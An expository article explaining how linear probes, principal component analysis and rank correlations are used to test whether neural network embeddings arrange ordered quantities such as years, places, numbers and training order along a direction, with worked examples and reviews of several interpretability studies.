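# Linear Probes and Principal Component Analysis as Tests for Order and Number Lines in Neural Network Embeddings

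## What probes, principal components and rank correlations measure

A neural network represents everything it processes as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A language model, for example, converts the word "seven" or the year 1914 into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and all its further steps are arithmetic on such vectors. Each vector is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so researchers can test whether the points for one, two and three, or for successive years, lie in order along some direction. They have done this for small networks trained on a single puzzle and for large language models, mostly using linear probes, principal component analysis (PCA), variance fractions and rank correlations.

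The tools are simple, and most are much older than language models, but people disagree about what the results mean. A row of points may reflect an order that the network has learned and relies on, or it may be a by-product of something else.

### Embeddings and ordinal variables

An embedding is the vector by which a network represents an item. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in an input table. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream. An item therefore has one embedding in the input table and another after each layer, and the embeddings after the layers also depend on the preceding text. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee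 and Tegmark, 2023) studied Llama-2 models whose embeddings have between 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates.

An ordinal variable is a property whose values have an order, such as a rank in a league table, the size an adjective describes, or the year of an event. Only some ordinal variables have meaningful distances between their values. For example, 1914 and 1918 are four years apart, but there is no defined distance between "tiny" and "small".

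A direction in embedding space is a vector u of length 1. The projection of an embedding x on u is the number u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …, which gives the item's position along that direction. If the projections always rise or always fall as the variable increases, the direction is a number line. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this strict sense. Researchers also apply it to directions that nearly follow the order.

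### Five claims about an order

The statement that a network "has a number line" can mean at least five things:

1. Some function, however complicated, gives an item's rank from its embedding: the order is decodable.
2. A linear function is enough: the order is linearly decodable.
3. The order accounts for more of the differences between the embeddings than anything else does: it dominates the variance.
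4. The model uses the order to produce its output.
5. The model uses it by one particular algorithm.

Decodability alone is a weak claim, because a lookup table can map any five distinct embeddings to their ranks, and a flexible enough decoder amounts to such a table. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", a phrase that *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) brings into machine learning. Objects in a scene may be decodable from activity in the retina, but this does not mean that the retina recognises objects. If each layer of a network computes its output only from the layer before it, no layer can contain information about the input that the previous layer lacked, so a perfect decoder could read from an earlier layer anything it could read from a later one.

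This is why most researchers restrict the decoder to a linear function. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that several groups prefer simple probes, while Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. Distinguishing the two kinds of decodability resolves much of this disagreement, because a complex probe tests whether the information is there in any form and a linear one tests whether a weighted sum can read it. Weighted sums matter because a transformer's layers begin by computing them. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted both kinds of probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In the largest Llama-2 model, the linear probe explained 91.1% of the variance in new places' coordinates and a small nonlinear network explained 92.6%. For the dates of news headlines in the smallest model, the linear probe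 did better, at 56.4% against 46.7%.

A linear probe can recover an order perfectly even when that order accounts for only a small part of how the embeddings differ. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a speech model, wav2vec2. Linear probes on its embeddings recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher score for speaker identity doesn't mean that it shapes the embeddings more, because the two scores don't measure contribution on a common scale.

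A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, because a researcher fits the probe after the model has been trained and the model never runs it. Belinkov treats this disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into networks' internal computations, still classes decodability as a correlational claim, and notes that an embedding may contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. A label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final vector is Z itself. The model gives class zero the score 0 and class one the score Z − 2, and outputs the class with the higher score. Since Z − 2 is either −2 or −1, the model always outputs class zero, even though a probe can recover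 Z from the final vector without error.

In trained networks too, a probe can read information accurately from vectors that don't affect the output, and poorly from vectors that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. It tested whether the models used the vectors at the objects' positions by replacing them with vectors from another image, the usual method, called activation patching. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from these vectors, but replacing them did not affect the predictions. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the predictions, although probes recovered little of the count there.

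Evidence that a model relies on a line to decide which of two numbers is larger does not show which algorithm it uses. The model might subtract one number's projection from the other's and take the sign, or it might sort each number into a coarse bin along the line and compare the bins. Deleting the line's direction would impair both methods.

Probes, variance fractions and rank correlations are computed from a model's embeddings without using its output. They show only whether an order is decodable, linearly decodable or dominant in those embeddings.

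### Collecting, averaging and centring the vectors

The researcher starts with n labeled items, runs each through the model and stores one vector per item from a chosen layer. The vectors form a table X with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of coordinates in each vector.

Many items span several tokens, but only one vector per item can go into the table, so a weak score may reflect a poor choice of token rather than the absence of an order. Gurnee and Tegmark keep the vector at the last token of a name, because in these models each token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole name. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, instead averages the vectors of all the tokens in a word, such as the two halves of a split month name. AlQuabeh and colleagues write prompts that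 repeat numbers in a pattern, such as "a=a, b=b, x=", take the vector at the final equals sign, and keep only the numbers that the model then reproduces correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting ten random tokens before a name caused a surprising drop in probe performance, and that for headlines, the vector at a full stop after the text gave better results than the one at the last word.

When many examples share a value of the variable, researchers may average their embeddings first. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied four ordinal variables in three open models, including the nesting depth of brackets in code and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. They averaged the embeddings of all examples with each value to get a centroid, then ran PCA on the centroids alone. They warn that the centroids can lie nearly on a line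 even when individual tokens are scattered far from any line.

The fraction of variance along a direction can depend heavily on whether it is computed over individual examples or centroids, even for the same embeddings, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. Suppose that the centroids vary along the rank direction with variance 10, and that individual examples scatter around their centroid with variance 100 along one other direction. Among individual examples, the rank direction accounts for 10/110 of the variance, or 9%. Averaging over 100 independent examples per value reduces the scatter variance from 100 to 1, so the rank direction then accounts for 10/11, or 91%.

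The last preparatory step is to centre X by subtracting each column's mean from its entries, so that the mean of the points is at the origin. All formulas below assume centred columns.

### Finding principal components

PCA rotates the coordinate axes so that they line up with the directions in which the points spread most. The spread in every direction follows from the covariance matrix

C = XᵀX / (n − 1),

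where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. The variance of the points along a unit vector u is uᵀCu. The first principal component, PC1, is the unit vector that makes this as large as possible, PC2 is the best one at right angles to PC1, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the solution: the components are the eigenvectors of C, the vectors that C only stretches, so that

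Cuₖ = λₖuₖ,

and the stretching factor λₖ is exactly the variance along component k. The variance fraction of PC1 is

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d).

Singh uses this fraction as a measure of how close embeddings lie to a line. There is no natural threshold for "close". Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% of total variance as a common but subjective cut-off for deciding how many components to keep.

PCA does not use the labels, so an ordered PC1 is impressive because nothing in the procedure favoured the order. However, PCA assumes that large variance marks important structure, which Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes as a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. One of his failure cases is a person on a ferris wheel. A single variable, the angle of the wheel, describes every position, but the positions form a circle, and PCA returns two straight axes, neither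 of which is the angle.

The variance fraction also contains no information about order. If one point lies far from a tight cluster of the others, PC1 explains a large share of the variance however the points inside the cluster are arranged. Bassi and Tomar report that for bracket depth, PC1 explains more than 90% of the variance among centroids in the middle and late layers of all three models, and they describe the result as a one-dimensional curve. In their similarity plot for layer 8 of one of the models, Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 stands apart and depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction. Much of the variance on PC1 may therefore come from the difference between no brackets and some brackets.

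As Jolliffe and Cadima point out, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because if u satisfies the eigenvector equation, so does −u. One program may return the numbers in ascending order along PC1 and another in descending order, with no difference in meaning. PCA also depends on the units of the coordinates. Some software divides each column by its standard deviation by default before the analysis, which changes both the components and their variance fractions.

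### Correlating positions with rank

The researcher next projects every item on PC1, which gives n positions p₁, …, pₙ, and compares them with the labels y₁, …, yₙ. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the pairs lie on a straight line:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where a bar denotes a mean. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation ρ is the same formula with each number replaced by its place in the sorted list. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

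ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between an item's place by position and its place by label. Any strictly rising relation gives ρ = 1, and any strictly falling one gives ρ = −1. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, the relevant quantity is the absolute value. Bassi and Tomar call |ρ| between the labels and PC1 an ordinality score, which they compute after an attention head, one of the units that move information between token positions, has transformed the centroids. Singh correlates the positions with the rank itself.

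The order may not appear on PC1. When Singh ran the digits 0 to 9 through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model, "0" lay far from the other nine along PC1, and the order appeared on PC2, with a correlation of about 0.81. Singh therefore also reports the highest absolute correlation among the top three components. This is sensible when a model stores many features besides the order, but searching several components also makes a high correlation more likely by chance.

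### Fitting and scoring a probe

A linear probe drops the requirement that the direction carry much variance. It is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, ŷ = w·x + b, with weights that the researcher chooses so that ŷ comes close to the label. Large models have thousands of coordinates and there are often fewer items than that, in which case infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Ridge regression picks one by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimises

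Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + α|w|²,

with y centred as well, and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. A larger α gives smaller weights. Gurnee and Tegmark set α by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training items: they fit the probe without one item, predict that item, repeat for all items, and keep the α with the smallest error.

The score that matters comes from items that played no part in the fit. Held-out R² is

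R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

taken over those items. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe did no better than naming the mean label each time. The value can fall below zero, because nothing stops a probe from doing worse than the mean. With leave-one-out scoring this happens easily. A probe that has picked up nothing and always predicts the mean of the remaining n − 1 items scores 1 − (n/(n − 1))², which for ten digits is −0.23. Singh's digit probe dipped below zero in the middle layers, where the outlying "0" most disturbs the fit.

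Held-out R² and ρ can disagree sharply. If a probe predicts 11, 13 and 15 for three held-out items labelled 1, 3 and 5, the order is perfect and ρ = 1, but R² = 1 − 300/8 = −36.5. Gurnee and Tegmark found a milder disagreement when they fitted probes on only the k largest principal components. As k grew, ρ rose much faster than R². They infer that space and time account for enough variance to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the remaining components to convert the model's scale into degrees and dates. The first few components separated types of item, such as cities from landmarks, so even here the largest variance came from item type rather than from space or time.

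Some researchers, such as Bassi and Tomar in their work on bracket depth, treat the values of an ordinal variable as categories and report classification accuracy. Accuracy ignores order, so misreading a depth of 4 as 5 counts the same as misreading it as 10. For order of magnitude, Bassi and Tomar used ridge regression and found that it could be decoded linearly even though the centroids did not form a clean line. The best held-out R² was between 0.54 and 0.69 depending on the model, but it took four or five components to explain 90% of the variance among the centroids, which followed no clear order in the PCA plot.

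Partial least squares (PLS) combines features of PCA and a probe. PCA maximises the variance of the projections, whereas the first PLS direction maximises their covariance with the label. For centred data, this direction is Xᵀy scaled to length 1. Since covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, PLS favours directions that follow the label and have some variance. Because PLS uses the labels, it needs to be tested on held-out items, like any other probe. AlQuabeh and colleagues applied PCA and PLS to numbers in six models, each time at the layer where the method gave its best fit. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, PC1 held 48% of the variance but had a ρ of only 0.41 with the numbers' values, while PLS gave a ρ of 0.93.

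### Five items worked through

All these quantities can be computed by hand for five items with ranks 1 to 5. Consider first only two coordinates.

| Rank | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Sum of squares | 40 | 14 | 90 |
| ρ with rank | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has mean zero, so the data are already centred. The products of the first two columns sum to −8 + 2 + 0 − 2 + 8 = 0, so the columns are uncorrelated and the principal components are the coordinate axes. PC1 is the first coordinate, which accounts for 40/54 = 74% of the variance. The items lie along it in perfect order (ρ = 1), so a researcher would report a number line.

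PC2, the second coordinate, accounts for 26% of the variance and has ρ = 0, but it still depends on rank. Its values fall from 2 to −2 and rise again to 2. Each value equals a quarter of the squared first coordinate, minus 2, so the five points lie on a parabola. The zero correlation here means only that PC2 has no overall upward or downward trend with rank. An arch like this is easy to overlook in a table of correlations if the points are never plotted.

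Adding the third coordinate, which is uncorrelated with the other two and with rank, raises the total sum of squares by 90 to 144. PC1 is now the third coordinate, with 90/144 = 62.5% of the variance. PC1 puts the items in the order 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, so ρ = 0. The number order is now on PC2, with 40/144 = 28% of the variance, and the arch is on PC3, with 10%. Someone who looked only at PC1 would conclude that the network has no number line, although the first coordinate has not changed.

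A linear readout is unaffected, because the rank equals exactly 3 plus half the first coordinate in both versions. With centred ranks −2 to 2, Xᵀy is (20, 0, 0), so the ridge weights are (20/(40 + α), 0, 0). At α = 0 the first weight is 0.5 and the fit is perfect. At α = 10 it shrinks to 0.4, which moves the predictions closer to the mean and lowers R² to 0.96, while ρ stays at 1. PLS also finds the order in its first component, whose direction is proportional to Xᵀy and therefore lies along the first coordinate however large the third becomes.

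The example also shows the difference between how well a label can be decoded from an embedding and how much of the embedding's variance the label explains. Shen and colleagues propose running the probe backwards, predicting the embedding from the label, and measuring the share of variance left unexplained. Rank explains 74% of the variance in the two-coordinate embeddings and 28% in the three-coordinate ones, although the decoding R² is 1 in both cases.

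An unpenalised probe fitted to any four of the items predicts the fifth exactly, so the leave-one-out R² is also 1. Swapping the labels of the last two items, to give 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, shows why this check is useful. A probe fitted to all five items still reaches an R² of 0.96, because three weights and a constant can closely fit almost any five labels, but the leave-one-out R² is −4.4.

Finally, suppose the researcher standardises the three coordinates first. Each then has variance 1, a third of the total, so no direction dominates and PC1 could be any direction. Whether the order "dominates the variance" therefore depends on the choice of units as well as on the embeddings.

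### What a high rank correlation leaves open

ρ depends only on the order of the positions, so the spacing between them does not affect it. Positions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and positions of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 both have ρ = 1 with rank. Pearson's r with rank is 1 for the first set and 0.76 for the second.

This matters when a researcher wants to know how the numbers are spaced. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked whether language models compress large numbers, as a logarithmic scale does, and fitted a growth factor to the gaps between successive powers of ten along the projection. The factor would be 10 if the projection kept the true values and 1 if it were logarithmic. Across the six models, it ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 on PC1 and from 1.15 to 14.87 on the PLS direction. The rank correlations were mostly high under both methods and do not reflect this difference. Because PLS uses the raw values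 as its target, it favours a direction that sets the largest numbers far apart, and so can hide compression that is visible with PCA, which does not use the values.

A high ρ is also compatible with a complete lack of order at close range. Suppose that n items fall into g equal groups, that the projection sorts the groups perfectly, and that the order inside each group is random. The ranks 1 to n have variance (n² − 1)/12. Of this, (m² − 1)/12 lies within the groups, where m = n/g is the size of a group, and the rest, (n² − m²)/12, lies between them. On average the random order inside the groups adds nothing to the covariance, so the between-group part is all that remains, and the expected correlation is

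ρ = (n² − m²) / (n² − 1) ≈ 1 − 1/g².

The rank correlation ρ is 0.75 with only two groups, 0.89 with three, 0.94 with four and 0.99 with ten. It is even higher if the items in each group share a single position, although the projection then contains no information about order within the groups. In that case ρ is the square root of 1 − 1/g², where g is the number of groups, which gives 0.97 for four groups. R² has the same problem, because a probe that predicts only the mean rank of an item's group also has an R² of about 1 − 1/g².

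Researchers often sample numbers in groups. AlQuabeh and colleagues drew theirs from 1 to 20 and from windows of forty around powers of ten, and obtained a ρ between 0.93 and 0.97 on PC1 in five of the six models. A model that sorted four to six such windows perfectly would score in the same range even if it ordered the numbers within each window, such as 985 and 1,015, at random. Distinguishing a continuous line from a short row of clusters requires computing ρ separately within each group.

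## The view that language models place ordered things along a direction

The simplest explanation for a successful probe is that the model has arranged the items by the property the probe predicts. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to the death years of thousands of historical figures, leaving out Dante, and the probe then dates Dante correctly. The name "Dante" contains no year, so the date must come from what the model has learned about him. The probe is only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out the date alone, and it uses the same weights for poets, queens and astronomers. On this view, one set of weights can date so many people it was not fitted to only because the model has already put earlier and later people at different positions along one direction. Developers train language models only to predict the next token, so the model would have learned this order without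 being trained to produce it.

### From antonym axes to a general hypothesis

The idea began with static embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. In these embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen", which suggests that a relation between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset. Researchers can try the same arithmetic on graded properties such as size. If "large" minus "small" gives a direction for size, animals should fall along it in order, from mouse to whale.

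Grand, Blank and colleagues tested this view in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), an earlier version of which appeared in 2018 as *Semantic projection*. They used GloVe, a set of static embeddings with 300 coordinates. To get a size axis, they averaged the nine vector differences between the words "large", "big" and "huge" and the words "small", "little" and "tiny". They projected nouns onto such axes and compared the positions with human ratings for 52 pairings of a category with a feature, such as animals by danger. The median Pearson correlation was 0.47, compared with a median of 0.76 between individual raters and the average of the other raters. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost.

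These correlations are modest, but they can't come from overfitting, because the axis is built from six adjectives and not from the ratings. Grand and colleagues shuffled the nouns 10,000 times to estimate chance performance, and the axes did significantly better than chance in 31 of the 52 pairings. Both ends of the scale were necessary. Projecting on "large, big, huge" or its equivalent alone gave a median correlation of 0.18, and projecting on the other end alone gave 0.

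The general form of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes it as the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions, and stresses that it remains a hypothesis, with known features that do not fit on one line. For yes-or-no attributes there is an exact version, due to Park and colleagues and restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026): adding a multiple of the attribute's direction to an embedding raises the probability that the attribute is present. For an ordinal variable y, the natural counterpart is that each embedding has the form

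x = g(y)u + r,

where u is a fixed direction, g is a rising function and r contains everything else about the item.

Even if this holds, a probe may not be able to recover y. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes the claim that the model represents features linearly from the claim that a linear function can recover them. The first can be true without the second when a model stores more features than it has coordinates. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so projecting x on u gives g(y) plus some interference from r. The paper proves that the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons when both claims hold, so the limited number of neurons is not a good objection to the hypothesis.

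There is also some choice about g. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For an ordinal variable, the right test is rank correlation if g can be any increasing function, and held-out R² if g must be a straight line.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that such directions form in a simplified model in which hidden concepts generate the text. They form because the network learns the probabilities of the next token in different contexts, whatever its architecture. This proof makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it does not show that any particular ordinal variable gets a direction in a real language model.

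### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark's study has become a standard example. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, cites it first among the empirical evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that nearly all the evidence for the hypothesis concerned binary or categorical features. To test continuous ones, they collected six datasets of names with coordinates or dates. The table gives the held-out R² of linear probes fitted to activations 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model.

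| Dataset | Items | Predicted label | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
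| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The probe's scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This is good evidence that the model itself produces some of the order the probe finds, because every layer's embedding has the same number of coordinates, so the probe has no more freedom in the middle of the model than at the start. The improvement with model size is harder to interpret, since larger models also have longer embeddings. Pythia, another family of models, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on much less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion.

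Nonlinear probes fitted for comparison never improved on these scores by more than 0.02. If the dates were stored in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, the nonlinear probes should have scored clearly higher. The comparison does not rule out a more complicated structure that a linear probe can still read easily.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the possibility that a model has no map, but has a separate direction for each country that indicates whether a place is in it. A probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would put every city at the centre of its country and get a high R², although it would have learned the geography from its labels.

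To test this, they left out whole countries when fitting the probe and then predicted the locations of places in those countries. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries of historical figures, decades of art and years of headlines. If the model stored only which group each item belongs to, the probe could not place the items in a missing group. For each item, they measured the proximity error, which is the fraction of items whose predicted positions are closer to that item's true position than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5.

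For the 70B model, leaving a country out of the probe's training data raised the error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. The error for dates rose much less, from 0.115 to 0.119 for a missing century, from 0.105 to 0.122 for a missing decade and from 0.182 to 0.200 for a missing year. For missing countries, the probe usually got the direction from the centre of the map right and the distance wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model has learned relative positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They call this weak evidence, because a hierarchy of membership features that ignores national borders could produce the same pattern.

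The results for dates have a similar weakness. Nearly every century left out of the probe's training data lies between two centuries that were included. If the embeddings of people from the fifteenth century mix features typical of the fourteenth and the sixteenth, a probe will place them between the two, whether or not the model has a general direction for time.

They also checked whether different kinds of item share a direction by leaving out one kind at a time, such as all the books. For historical figures in the 70B model, this did not change the error. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the rank correlation stayed high. The probe had apparently put the omitted items in the right order but shifted them all together.

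Finally, they looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. The output of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing that neuron's output at different values changed the decade the model predicted after "was written in 19" for all three works they tried. Setting one of the neurons for place to zero hurt the model's predictions most in passages where the next word was usually "Europe".

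Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned linear representations of space and time that work across types of item, and that these are basic ingredients of a "world model". They did not claim to have found a full causal model of the world, and their evidence that the models use these directions came from the neurons, not the probes. They conjectured that the underlying structure is a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place or date stored as a combination of the nearest ones. If so, a linear probe would recover a line even though the model does not store the places or dates along one.

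### An order that no text contains

Years and places come up often in writing, so a critic can suspect that a probe is picking up the words that surround a name. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, avoided this problem by studying how recently a model was trained on something. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless aliases and divided the aliases into six groups. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another, with five passes over each. Afterwards they asked the model new questions about the aliases and averaged the embeddings for each group, which gave six centroids.

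Krasheninnikov and colleagues defined their axis as the difference between the centroids of the first and last groups, averaged over two training runs and several prompts. In those two runs and two others, all six centroids lay along it in the order of training. In the runs used to define the axis, the positions of the first and last groups are more or less fixed in advance, so only the four middle groups test the order. The other two runs were not used to define it, and six points in random order would match the training order only once in 720 times. The lines from all four runs were also roughly parallel, although the aliases and prompts differed. The researchers suspect that the direction already existed in the model before they trained it further.

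To see whether this also worked for single aliases, the researchers fitted linear probes to tell the first group from the last. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on aliases they had not been fitted to. Accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, when the researchers shuffled the labels, used the model from before the extra training, or mixed all the groups together from the start. The test on the earlier model rules out the possibility that the groups' aliases simply looked different.

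The researchers leave open exactly what the direction represents. Retraining on one group moved that group to the recent end, as expected, but giving a group 15 passes instead of five also moved it that way. After 30 further passes over all the groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, yet the centroids were still in their original order and the probe was still about 63% accurate. Familiarity or confidence might explain part of this, but the probes mostly kept their accuracy when the researchers matched the groups on measures of the model's confidence and on the size and spread of the embeddings' values.

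The order also accounts for little of the variation among embeddings. The first two principal components of the six centroids accounted for 72% and 10.4% of the variance among the centroids, but the plane they span contained only 1.13% of the variance among individual embeddings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that the model can learn to use the direction, though they do not claim that it does so in ordinary operation. After they trained a two-group version to name the group that an alias came from, it answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that training.

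### Rankable images

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, looked for the same kind of structure in image models. They call a model rankable for an attribute if its embeddings contain a number line for it. They fitted linear regressions to seven attributes in nine datasets and seven image models, and measured ρ on new images. Their comparisons are unusually informative, because they include the same networks before any training, a nonlinear probe, and networks trained further on the attribute itself. These are some of the averages over the seven models:

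| Attribute | Untrained network, linear | Trained network, linear | Trained network, nonlinear | Further trained on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Decade of a photograph | 0.324 | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.722 |
| Head tilt up or down | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Head turn left or right | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
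| Head tilt sideways | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | 0.859 |

Zero is the wrong baseline because a network with random weights already gives a ρ of 0.4 for tilting the head up or down, presumably by passing on simple properties of the image. For most attributes, training raises the score far above this and a nonlinear probe adds almost nothing, as the linear view predicts. The other two head angles are exceptions. The networks can clearly learn them, but the ordinary embeddings contain little of their order in linear form.

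A direction computed from just two images, one from each extreme, reached a ρ of about 0.75 for age in the Adience dataset. Two images leave little room for fitting, so this result is harder to dismiss than a regression on thousands of labels. But the directions only partly carry over between datasets. An age axis fitted to Adience had a ρ of 0.68 on another collection of faces, and an axis fitted to that collection had a ρ of 0.55 on Adience. The cosine of the angle between the two axes was 0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

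Sonthalia and colleagues fitted an axis to aesthetic ratings in one dataset. It ranked photographs in a different dataset by crowd size (ρ = 0.49) slightly better than it ranked photographs by a second set of aesthetic ratings (ρ = 0.45). The label "aesthetic" therefore looks doubtful for this axis, which suggests that an axis fitted to one attribute may follow another property that varies with it.

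### The papers of September 2026

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, returned to the method of the antonym axes, with texts from different dates in place of adjectives. They took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a period, added up the differences between their embeddings, and ranked other texts by projecting them on the result. This works with commercial models that return only a final embedding for each text. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ,

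τ = 2(C − D) / [n(n − 1)],

where C is the number of pairs of items in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. With no ties, a proportion (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs is in the right order.

For State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, an axis built from three pairs of speeches put about 90% of all pairs in order with one model (τ = 0.79) and about 80% with another (τ = 0.59). The median for the antonym axes was 65% (τ = 0.30). For daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, the researchers also built axes from randomly chosen days. These axes ranked the news far better when the researchers sorted the days into an earlier and a later half than when they assigned them to the halves at random, so the order is not confined to the two ends of the period.

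However, the axes did not reliably order days outside the period they were built from, whether those days came later or earlier. Axes built from days close to the period of interest also worked better than a single axis for the whole span. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the changing topics of the news rather than a universal sense of time. This conclusion seriously qualifies the linear view, and it is consistent with the results for missing centuries, where the probe mostly had to interpolate.

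Using only place names and two pairs of places, the researchers got a τ of 0.795 for longitude and 0.615 for latitude. A single straight axis for longitude has to split the globe somewhere, usually in the Pacific. But an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan ordered the cities across that split with a τ of 0.848, so they suspect that the models represent longitude as a circle.

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested the hypothesis on relations between words, such as singular and plural or part and whole. These are not ordinal variables, but the paper shows how a linear test can give a perfect score for the wrong reason. For each of 40 relations, they joined the embeddings of two words into one long vector and looked for a matrix M that sends related pairs to zero and unrelated pairs to vectors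 of length 1 or more. The error is the average squared length of the related pairs' vectors after M is applied. It was zero for grammatical relations in GloVe and in two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. It averaged 0.45 to 0.47 for factual relations and 0.81 to 0.92 for relations of meaning.

The zeros are almost guaranteed. A joined pair of GloVe vectors has 600 coordinates, but each word-formation relation had only 101 to 202 related pairs. Some directions are therefore perpendicular to every related pair, and a matrix M that projects onto only those directions sends all the related pairs to zero. If each word has one partner, mismatched pairs will generally not be perpendicular to these directions, so M can be scaled until their images are long enough. The same would happen with randomly shuffled partners.

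Relations with many partners have the opposite problem. Suppose word a goes with b and b′, and a′ goes with b but not b′. The joined vector for (a′, b′) equals the vector for (a′, b) minus that for (a, b) plus that for (a, b′). If M sends those three to zero, it must also send the unrelated pair to zero, whatever the embeddings are. The scores may therefore depend mainly on how many partners each word has. The study reports no scores for held-out pairs or shuffled partners, which would have shown whether they do.

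### Predictions that separate the view from its rivals

High accuracy on a random sample of held-out items is weak evidence for this view, because a set of features marking membership in categories would also produce it, as would embeddings that only reflect which words tend to occur near a name. Items that differ systematically from those used to find the direction provide a stronger test, because the view's predictions about them are more likely to fail if it is wrong.

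If there is one direction for time, it should also order dates outside the range used to find it. A probe fitted to the years 1500 to 1800 should place people from the twentieth century after everyone else. We have no reason to expect this if the probe depends on topics that come and go. The news axes failed the test. The training-order axis passed a version of it, because the difference between the fifth and sixth groups alone put the first four in order. However, axes from the earliest groups misplaced some of their neighbours.

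The view also predicts that when a researcher adds a growing multiple of the direction to an embedding, the model's answers will move steadily through the order, for example from the 1950s to the 1960s and then the 1970s. The same direction should work for both a song and a book. If the model had a separate feature for each decade instead, there would be no reason to expect its answers to pass through the decades in between. If only the probe uses the direction, adding it should leave the model's answers unchanged, however well the direction predicts the dates.

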